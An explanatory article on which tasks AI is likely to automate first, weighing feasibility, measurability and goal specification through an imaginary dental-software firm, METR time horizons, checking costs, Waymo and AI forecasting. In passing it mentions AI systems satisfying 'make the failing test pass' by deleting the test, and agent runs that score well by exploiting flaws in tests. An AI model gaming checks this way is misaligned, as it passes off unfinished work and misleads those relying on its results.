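# Which tasks AI is likely to automate first: feasibility, measurability and the difficulty of specifying goals

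## Tasks, jobs and the three criteria

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. It has always reached some kinds of work long before others. Punched cards were controlling silk looms in 1801, but computers took over the calculations in book-keeping only in the last third of the twentieth century. Artificial intelligence (AI) is also spreading unevenly, and economists, forecasters and AI researchers disagree about the order. Much of the disagreement is about three properties of a piece of work. Feasibility is whether a system can do the work reliably enough and at a lower cost than a person. Measurability is how quickly, cheaply and accurately someone can judge whether an attempt succeeded. Specification difficulty is how hard it is to state the goal so that achieving it as stated gives people what they wanted.

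An imaginary firm that sells appointment software to dental clinics can illustrate how the three criteria differ. It would like AI to process supplier invoices, fix bugs in its software, and choose its next product.

### Why economists count tasks

The firm's accounts clerk reads invoices, matches them to orders, rings suppliers about missing deliveries and warns the owner when cash runs short. AI might take over the first two tasks but not the others, so it is hard to say whether AI can replace the clerk. Economists therefore treat a job as a bundle of tasks. In a review of attempts to predict automation, the research group Epoch AI uses the labour economist David Autor's definition of a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". Moving an object and resolving a discrepancy between two records both count.

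Estimates of automation risk depend heavily on whether they assess whole occupations or individual tasks. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers which occupations machines could take over, extrapolated from the replies, and put about half of US employment at high risk. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and colleagues redid the estimate using tasks and got 9% across the rich countries of the OECD. The two figures cover different countries, but Epoch AI reports that other task-based studies also found a substantially lower high-risk share. Task-based estimates are lower because most jobs include something that the machines of the day could not do.

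Most of this research draws on O*NET, a US government database that describes occupations task by task. Its current version holds 17,951 task statements for 894 occupations. Most exposure indices, which score how far AI could affect an occupation's tasks, rely on it. Researchers also use it to track actual AI use. Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, matched conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks and reported that in 49% of jobs, people had used the model for at least a quarter of the tasks. That figure includes any task that anyone has done with the model and does not measure job losses.

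### Automation and augmentation

AI can automate a task or augment the person doing it. In automation, a machine does the whole task without a person. In augmentation, a person still does or checks the task, but the machine helps them do it faster or better. For example, a chatbot augments a clerk's work when it drafts a letter to a supplier that the clerk then reads and sends. If a system reads, matches and pays an invoice without the clerk's involvement, the firm has automated that task.

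A task is augmented if a person checks the AI's output and automated if nobody does. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds a model of the firm around this distinction. Its example is a data scientist whose work has five steps: define the business question, fetch the data, build the analysis, draft a report and present the findings. Suppose the scientist asks an AI system for the report, and the system fetches the data and runs the analysis to produce it. Fetching the data and building the analysis are then automated, since nobody looks at their output. Drafting the report is augmented, because the scientist checks it. Defining the question and presenting the findings stay manual.

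The paper calls the three AI steps a chain. The scientist checks only the end of the chain, so a longer one needs no more checking than a short one, but it fails more often. If a system gets each step right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all three right only about 73% of the time. The firm gains by lengthening the chain as long as the checking and manual work it saves are worth more than the extra failures. As a result, the firm can end up giving AI a step that a person would do better or more cheaply in isolation, because AI already does the steps on either side of it.

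To test this, Demirer and colleagues combined data on Claude use with practitioners' documentation of the order of steps in business processes. Steps done by AI sat next to one another far more often than they would by chance, and similar steps were more likely to be done by AI in workflows where AI also did the neighbouring steps. No record of the order exists for the wider range of occupations, so a language model supplied it, which makes that evidence weaker, though it points the same way. A list of the tasks that AI can do is therefore only a first guess at what a firm will automate. For example, reading an invoice and matching it to an order are adjacent steps, so a firm will probably automate both or neither.

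Both modes are common in practice. In September 2025 Anthropic classified 77% of business use through its programming interface, where a firm's own software calls the model, as automation. On its chat site the share was about half, and in data from November 2025 augmentation was ahead there, at 52% of conversations to 45%. These labels describe whether people delegate the whole request or go back and forth with the model. They do not show whether anyone checked the result afterwards, so they probably overstate automation in the strict sense.

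The same task can also fall on either side. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) compared blog posts written in its chat products with those written in Claude Code, a tool in which the model works through long tasks with little supervision. The median chat conversation took 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session contained one human prompt. The requests were similar, but people had chosen to work in different ways.

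### The routine-task prediction and Polanyi's point

Before language models, economists had a fairly successful theory of which tasks machines take over, set out by Autor, Levy and Murnane in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They started from what a computer does, which is to follow stored instructions that specify in advance what to do in every contingency. The Jacquard loom of 1801 already worked this way. They call a task "routine" if explicit rules can cover it completely, regardless of how often people do it or how dull they find it. They classed driving through city traffic as nonroutine, for example, even though it is an everyday chore.

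From this they predicted that computers would replace people in record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service and repetitive assembly. Computers would make people more productive at nonroutine mental work, where their examples were medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and managing. Cleaning and truck driving would see little effect either way. A short equation carries the argument:

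Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Routine labour and computers are added together, so one can replace the other, and pay for routine work has to fall when the price of computers falls. Nonroutine labour multiplies that sum, so more computing makes each hour of nonroutine work worth more, and workers move towards nonroutine work.

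US data from 1960 to 1998 fitted this prediction. Autor and colleagues scored each kind of task on a scale where the average for 1960 was 50. By 1998 nonroutine interactive work, such as managing and persuading, had risen to 62, and routine mental work had fallen to 44. The shifts were small in the 1960s, before most firms had computers, and largest in the industries that computerised fastest. This evidence is correlational, but Autor and colleagues checked two rival explanations, rising education and the entry of more women into paid work, and found the same shifts within education groups and within each sex. Almost half of the estimated effect on demand for graduates came from changes within the same occupations, which is another reason to count tasks rather than jobs.

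The paper used Michael Polanyi's 1966 observation that "we can know more than we can tell" to explain why computers had not taken over the other tasks. Learning the theory of the motor car thoroughly, for example, does not teach someone to drive. Economists call such skill tacit knowledge. It blocked automation because a programmer has to write the procedure down, and people cannot supply a procedure they cannot state.

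Even then, the obstacle could sometimes be avoided. A cash machine cannot verify a signature, but banks changed the task to suit the machine, and cash machines took over many of the bank teller's functions. At the imaginary firm, handling an invoice on a fixed electronic form was routine in this sense decades ago, but handling a scanned letter with a handwritten correction was not (the paper gives deciphering handwriting on a cheque as an example of a nonroutine task). Most bug fixing was also nonroutine, and choosing a product was even more clearly so. Autor and colleagues left open the possibility that this limit would change, writing that nonroutine mental tasks "do not (yet)" lend themselves to computerisation.

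### How a language model learns

Machine learning loosened the limit because people no longer had to state the rules. *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2020) describes how a learning system infers rules from inputs and their corresponding outputs. Autor's lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), summarise a similar, newer theory by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs. It holds that earlier technologies automated work that people could codify, while AI acquires tacit knowledge from examples and can therefore draft contracts, diagnose problems and advise on strategy. Two of those three tasks fall under headings that the 2003 paper listed as nonroutine.

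A language model, the kind of AI behind current chatbots and agents, learns in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers collect a very large body of text, including books, web pages and computer code. A training program feeds the model the start of a passage, and the model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The program then calculates a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word or fragment that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. The program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers very slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then goes on to the next passage.

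During training, the model learns grammar and book-keeping without being given rules for either. The only good continuation of "subtotal 400, tax at 20%, total" is 480, and adjustments over trillions of text fragments teach the model to handle invoices and much else that people never wrote down as rules.

Pretraining teaches a model only to continue text. The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards it for finishing a job. For example, developers give the model a program with a known bug and a set of tests that a correct repair would pass. The model makes, say, sixteen attempts, and four of them pass. The training program changes the model's internal numbers so that the sequences of steps in those four become more likely and those in the other twelve less likely. It then repeats this with thousands of other bugs. If reading the error log first tends to lead to a pass, the model will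 learn to do so, although no programmer demonstrated it.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) distinguishes scores based on feedback from people, feedback from another AI model, and verifiable rewards, which a computer calculates automatically, as with the tests above. The paper also describes start-ups that build virtual workplaces for this training, with an email inbox, a chat account, coding tools and a web browser. It points out that a model trained with verifiable rewards is not limited to the level of the best human worker, because the score does not depend on a human example.

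A programmer automating a task in 1990 needed an explicit procedure. Pretraining instead needs examples of the work, and reinforcement learning needs a score that separates good attempts from bad ones. Polanyi's driver cannot explain how to steer but can tell a safe journey from a crash, and that may be enough for training. The hard tasks are now those where judging an attempt is slow or expensive, or where nobody can say what a good result would be. How many tasks remain hard depends partly on how well skills learned on easily scored tasks carry over to other tasks, and researchers disagree about this.

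### The three criteria applied to one firm

Feasibility comes first in practice, since a firm will not automate what no system can do. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI output on text-based tasks from O*NET. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. (Other researchers report a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time.) Models have improved since, but an average success rate is not enough to show whether a task can be automated, because some tasks tolerate more failures than others. If three invoices in ten came out wrong, a clerk would have to check all ten, so the AI would at best augment the clerk's work. A bug fix that fails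 seven times in ten may still be worth having if each attempt costs pennies and tests catch the failures. A firm gets only one attempt, or a few, at its next product, so it has little room to discard failures in this way.

The three tasks differ widely in measurability. The firm can test a bug fix in minutes, at almost no cost, as often as it likes. It can check an invoice against the order and the delivery note the same day, and most of the errors it misses will surface when a supplier complains. The result of a product choice takes a year or two to arrive and also depends on the economy and the quality of the sales team, and the firm never learns what the rejected product would have earned. A quick check lets the firm trust a system with less supervision, and it gives developers the score that reinforcement learning needs. Verifier's law is the more general claim that the easier a task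 is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

Specification difficulty is how hard it is to state the goal completely. "Pay every valid invoice once, in full, by the due date" is nearly complete, although somebody must still decide what to do about a disputed delivery. "Make the failing test pass" is less complete, because a system can satisfy it by deleting the test. When a firm is choosing its next product, "the highest revenue next year" leaves out the firm's reputation, its staff and every later year, and the owners may disagree about what to add. Usage data offers some indirect evidence about how people delegate such work. Anthropic rated how much the model had to decide in different kinds of work, on a scale from one to five. Calculations and translations, which are easy to specify, scored lowest, while websites, games and presentations, where the user leaves many choices open,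 scored high. This suggests that people do delegate loosely specified work, but the ratings don't measure whether they got what they wanted.

Goals that are easy to measure are often easy to specify, but not always. For a company that sells to clinics, next year's revenue is easy to measure but poorly captures what the owners want. "A product that clinics still use in ten years" might describe the owners' goal fairly well, but it would take ten years to check.

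The usual candidates for early automation are software, research and business operations. Much of the work in all three is already done on computers, but each field includes tasks that score very differently on the criteria. Software work includes both fixing bugs and deciding what to build. In research, a computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, while a laboratory experiment may take months and produce ambiguous results. Business operations range from processing invoices to planning the firm's next product.

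## Feasibility: whether a system can do the task reliably and cheaply enough

People call a task feasible for AI when a system has done it once, does it almost every time, or does it for less than a person would cost. Years can pass between one stage and the next.

One success is enough when people need only one good result and can recognise it. Once a mathematical proof has been found and checked, the failed attempts don't matter. Some large software projects are similar. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early 2026 AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would have taken a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, and the goals were unusually precise.

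Invoices are different, because even a few errors mean the imaginary firm's clerk has to check every invoice. AI still falls short on much other office work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

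### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of reliability is the time horizon, from the research non-profit METR. It measures what an AI agent can do by how long the same work takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

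An AI agent then gets the same instructions and attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs that scored well by exploiting a flaw in the test, and correct those scores. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. α is higher for a more capable agent, and β is the rate at which success falls off as tasks get longer. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, and an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two lowers the log odds as much as going from 20 hours to 40. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it gives an 80% chance.

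Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and β is 0.7. Each doubling of task length then almost exactly halves the odds of success. The odds are even at 40 hours, 2 to 1 at 20 hours and 4 to 1 at 10 hours, so the 80% horizon is about 10 hours. If the same curve held up to 99%, the 99% horizon would be about 25 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% figure, because estimating it would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones would distort the result. But a firm that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred should expect to rely on such an agent only for tasks much shorter than 40 hours.

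The horizon measures difficulty and not how long the agent works. On tasks they complete, agents are usually several times faster than people.

An AI system that succeeds on about half the tasks of a given length can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that included its 50% horizon at the time, about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and found the same clustering. In 83% of the pairings of a system with a task, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

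Retrying helps a firm less when the system fails at the same tasks every time. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would yield at least one success 87.5% of the time. On the pattern METR found for GPT-5, no number of attempts would raise the success rate much past two thirds, because the system cannot do the remaining tasks.

### The figures up to November 2026

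METR published its first estimates in March 2025, using 170 tasks, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the set to 228 tasks, with 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. Using the new set, METR estimated a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days, compared with 165 days using the old one. The table gives METR's estimates from that release and Cotra's figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

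| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

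The intervals widen towards the bottom because few of the tasks were still hard enough for the models to fail. METR thought 19 of the software tasks would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on this set of tasks.

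On 20 November 2026, METR published a replacement in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that this trend comes from work that a program can score, and that the models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

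Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The old set had this weakness too, and Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of its tasks as having an expert's estimate instead of a valid timing. In the new set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Timing such long tasks is expensive, since several professionals would each have to spend days on a task and some would fail. The horizons of the newest models therefore depend on METR's least certain human times.

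### How much the number can bear

Errors in estimating how long tasks take people change the time horizon much more than its doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the calculation to allow for uncertain timings and failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could become anything from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that remains untested.

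The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Some of this is noise, but METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian questioned this assumption and replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend where the data bend. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, but climbs almost steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's versions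 also predicted success better on tasks held back from the fitting, by all twelve measures they used.

The correction mainly affects older systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time, their estimates followed METR's original trend almost exactly. The correction's practical effect in late 2026 is fairly small, because current models are well past the flat stretch. But it shows that equal steps in human time need not be equal steps in difficulty, and nobody has enough data to say whether another flat stretch exists among tasks that take weeks.

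Outside software, the time a task takes a person may be a poor predictor of its difficulty for AI. METR found only a weak link between the two on tasks that involve understanding video, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of office and professional tasks. For example, a system that does not know that the owner cancelled an order by phone cannot settle the invoice, however long it works, though the accounts clerk can do so in one minute. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, similarly concludes that the horizon is a useful summary of one benchmark but depends on which people set the baseline and which tasks they did, and that the logistic curve does not explain how a model fails.

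METR itself is careful about this. The people it times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project would usually be faster. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program checks one part of it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons derived from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A horizon of a working week is good evidence that AI can do substantial, well-defined software tasks, but weak evidence that it can do the clerk's work.

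### What a correct result costs

The price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen very fast. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score drops about 13-fold each year. Some prices have fallen faster. In January 2025 a model that could answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question, and within 18 months the price was 0.04 cents. A firm that always buys the newest model will not see all of these savings, because they come from holding ability constant.

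For many tasks, a lower price per AI attempt has little effect on the total cost, because most of the money goes on checking. If a clerk earns $30 an hour and takes six minutes to process an invoice by hand, each invoice costs $3. Suppose an AI attempt costs 5 cents, takes the clerk one minute (50 cents) to check, and is right nine times in ten. If the clerk reruns the failures until they are right, a correct invoice costs 55 cents divided by 0.9, or about 61 cents. If the price of an attempt then fell 13-fold, to 0.4 cents, a correct invoice would still cost about 56 cents.

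Cheaper models therefore matter most where a firm decides not to check every step or where checking is automatic, as it often is for bug fixes covered by tests.

### When to check only the end

Demirer and colleagues' model of chaining, in which a person checks only the end of a run of AI steps, is about that decision. A simplified version shows how much checking time depends on reliability. In this version, each check takes two minutes, running the AI costs nothing, and after a failed check the AI restarts the run with the same chance of success. The expected checking time is then two minutes divided by the chance that the run succeeds, which gives these results for a five-step process:

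| Success at each step | One check at the end | A check after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25.7 minutes | 16.7 minutes |
| 90% | 3.4 minutes | 11.1 minutes |
| 99% | 2.1 minutes | 10.1 minutes |

If each step succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed together 59% of the time. With two minutes per check, a clerk who checks only the final result spends an average of 3.4 minutes checking per successful run (2 ÷ 0.59), compared with 11.1 minutes when checking each step separately (5 × 2 ÷ 0.9). At 60% per step, the full run succeeds only 8% of the time, so the clerk would keep finding failures and starting again. The two approaches take the same checking time at about 67% per step.

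The firm can also check after some steps and not others. At 60% reliability, checking after the second, fourth and fifth steps takes the least time, 14.4 minutes. The best interval between checks grows quickly with reliability, from about two steps at 60% to nine or ten at 90% and about a hundred at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% therefore lets a system do about ten times as much work between checks, even though it looks like a modest gain on a benchmark.

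Automation may come in jumps. Demirer and colleagues show that as models improve, a firm can keep its old division of work for some time because it is still the cheapest, then hand over several steps at once when reliability crosses a threshold. The position of the steps also matters. If AI can do four steps in a row, one check covers them all, whereas four steps scattered between manual ones need four checks. In their data, workflows with scattered steps used AI for a smaller share of the work, even when AI was able to do the same share.

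Two of the assumptions are too favorable to AI. First, repeated attempts are not independent, as METR's results show. If the system cannot do a step, rerunning it will never work, and a clerk must do the step by hand. Second, a check at the end may miss an earlier error. If the AI reads the wrong total from an invoice and pays it, comparing the payment with the order will reveal the mistake, but a sales report built on the wrong month's data may look correct.

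Chaining also makes very long time horizons harder to interpret. Cotra observes that several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but a team can divide a month's work and almost always divides a year's work. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some agents might manage others and carry a project of any size forward. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole could itself take two months. Still, it might work for a large class of software, and the length of those projects would then be a poor predictor of whether AI could do them.

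### Driving as a test case

Driving does not fit the theory that short, measurable tasks are automated first. A trip across town takes a person 20 minutes, and anyone can see whether the car arrived without hitting something, yet driving took a long time to automate. In October 2005, five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in a race held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo, but Waymo did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

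Most of those 15 years went on rare situations. Ordinary traffic gives a car plenty of practice at keeping to a lane and stopping at lights, but much less at dealing with flooded roads or a police officer waving cars through a red light. At half a million rides a week, a fleet that handled 99.9% of trips correctly would still go wrong 500 times a week. Unlike a coding agent, a car can't discard a bad attempt and start again, and its mistakes can injure people.

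The rate of rare failures also takes a long time to measure, even though each failure is obvious when it happens. Roughly one person dies on US roads for every 80 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless system is no worse, a company would need to drive it about 240 million miles without a death. Less serious crashes are more common, so their rates can be compared sooner.

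Waymo's cars are now much more reliable than human drivers in cities, as measured by crashes with injuries. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June and found 82% fewer of these crashes than comparable human drivers have, Fortune reported in November 2026.

That reliability is uneven, as events the same month showed. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide, for the second time in 2026, but continued its city service of more than half a million rides a week. A human driver would rarely make either mistake, even one with a much worse overall crash record.

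Waymo has dealt with such situations partly by choosing where its cars go, much as banks changed the teller's work to suit the cash machine. That makes driving feasible on some roads before others, but Waymo has to map each new kind of road and test its cars there. A cheaper AI model also doesn't lower the price of the car or its sensors. Automating other physical work is likely to involve similar costs, though a warehouse owner can keep the public out.

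## Measurability: how quickly and cheaply success can be checked

How measurable a task is depends on what someone needs to know about it. One driverless taxi trip is easy to judge, but the death rate of a whole fleet is hard to measure. A check can also be fast and cheap without being accurate. A spell-checker can check a clinic's reminder letter instantly and for free, but it will miss a wrong appointment time.

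### Checking in training and checking in use

During reinforcement learning, a developer's computers may grade millions of attempts, most of which no person looks at. Each grade has to take very little time and money, but a few wrong grades do little harm if the errors are random. A buyer must decide whether to rely on a single output. The imaginary firm's clerk can spend a minute checking an invoice, which would be far too slow for training, but one missed error may cost the firm thousands of dollars.

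Some tasks are easy to grade in training and harder to check in use. A developer can generate a million artificial invoices from known totals, so a computer can grade every attempt to read them. A real invoice comes without a known total, so a clerk has to read it to check the AI's answer. Jokes are easy to check in use and harder to grade in training. A reader knows at once whether a joke is funny, but a developer cannot ask people to read millions of them. Another AI model can grade the jokes against written criteria, with some loss of accuracy.

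How easily an AI's work can be checked in use also affects what a firm can pay for. Economists call information verifiable if a contract or a court can rely on it. As the blog post *What Info Is Verifiable?* explains, people can insure themselves against rain but not against feeling discouraged, because a court can establish whether it rained. The post suggests that people treat a fact as verifiable mostly when many different sources would confidently give the same answer. The firm could pay an AI supplier for each bug fixed, since both sides can run the same tests. If it paid for each good product idea, the two sides would argue about which ideas were good.

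Murray writes in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that businesses have mostly adopted AI where they can check its output quickly, as in summaries, images and code. But developers also had plenty of text, images and code to train on, so the pattern alone can't show whether buyers' preference for quick checks or the supply of training data mattered more.

### Verifier's law and the conditions for practice

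The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei added a prediction, that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. A task is verifiable in this sense to the extent that it meets five conditions:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
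- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: a computer can check many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the score closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: the score shows which of two solutions is better, even if both are imperfect.

Wei's example of a problem that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best, has worked on problems like this. Because only one case matters, the system can keep guessing and checking until the answer is good. This avoids a common difficulty in machine learning, that of doing well on cases the model has never met.

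Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* gives a shorter list, based on whether an AI can practise a task. The setting must be resettable, so the AI can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automatic process can score each one. Resetting is not on Wei's list, and requiring it rules out some tasks that are easy to judge. A salesperson, for example, cannot repeat a first meeting with a clinic, whereas a coding agent can restore the original files after a failed repair.

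Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, connects measurability to the older theory of automation. He argues that in the 1980s, the best clue to whether a computer would take over a job was whether a programmer could specify the procedure, which is close to what Autor, Levy and Murnane meant by a routine task. He calls hand-written programs Software 1.0 and trained neural networks Software 2.0, and writes that Software 2.0 "easily automates what you can verify". On tasks that nobody can score automatically, an AI has to rely on imitating people or on skills that carry over from other training.

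Wei supports the law by pointing out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these were easy to verify. But Wei notes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison, which makes it weaker evidence for the law than it seems.

The computer scientist Alperen Keles offers factoring large numbers into primes as a counterexample. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying the primes, but a wrong answer doesn't show how to improve it. For example, 8,633 is 89 × 97. The guess 53 × 163 is off by only 6, though neither prime is right, while 89 × 101 is off by 356, though one prime is right. A model trained on this task would get a precise score for each guess but learn almost nothing from it. Keles concludes that AI improves where people can verify progress as well as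 success.

Wei's fifth condition, a continuous score, matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. Wei notes that a pass-or-fail score becomes continuous when averaged over many problems, but the average helps only if some attempts pass. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 tries, and the developer collects sixteen attempts at each problem. At least one attempt will pass on about one problem in 600. On the rest, every attempt scores zero, so the scores can't be used to favor one attempt over another.

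### Four tasks and a forecast

Wei illustrates the law with solving a sudoku, building a website on the scale of Instagram, fact-checking an essay, and proposing a new diet. The table shows how the five conditions apply to these tasks and to forecasting a political event.

| Task | Agreement on what is good | Fast to check | Many checks at once | Low noise | Ranks imperfect attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
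| Sudoku | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Poorly |
| Large website | Mostly | For visible functions | Partly | For visible functions | Yes |
| Factual essay | Mostly | No, hours | Slowly | Fairly | Yes |
| New diet | Mostly | No, years | At great expense | No | Yes |
| Forecast | Yes | No, months | Yes | Only over many questions | Yes |

A sudoku can take an hour to solve but a few seconds to check, because checking only requires confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once. This check is a poor way to rank incorrect grids, because a grid with only two clashes may still need a complete rework.

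A layperson can quickly check the parts of a website that a visitor sees, for example by uploading a photo and watching it appear, but can't tell whether the site stores passwords safely or could handle a million visitors at once. Much of the engineers' work goes into these invisible parts. A large website is therefore harder to check than Wei implies in saying that it takes engineers years to write but any layperson can quickly see whether it works.

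Some work takes longer to check than to produce. An AI model can write an essay with forty factual statements in seconds, and a person might need a day to trace them all. Wei cites Brandolini's law, an internet saying that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. Wei also gives the example of a diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a general population. Faster searching would help check the essay, because its facts are already on record, but not the diet, whose effects have not happened yet.

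### Forecasting

Forecasts can be checked objectively, but only after a delay, so they help show how much quick checking matters on its own. If quick checking were essential, AI should be poor at forecasting. AI was clearly worse than the best human forecasters until mid-2025, but it has almost caught up since then.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the bots did worse.

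| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individual professionals still did well, and four of the ten beat every bot. Adding more bots did not make the team better, and all 274 together scored −12.08.

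AI also did well in open competition. In the Metaculus Cup, people and machines compete each season on about fifty questions, such as who will win an election. Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reported that humans took the first two places in one 2026 contest and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third. In September an AI won the cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion on a separate benchmark. (Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.)

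A win on fifty questions is weak evidence, because a single forecast is a poor measure of the person or machine that made it. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. A common scoring rule takes the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster who said 70% is right about the odds but gets the worse score the three times in ten that the event doesn't happen. That forecaster's average lead is only 0.01 per question, and a lead of that size would normally need about 320 such questions to pass the usual 95% test for chance.

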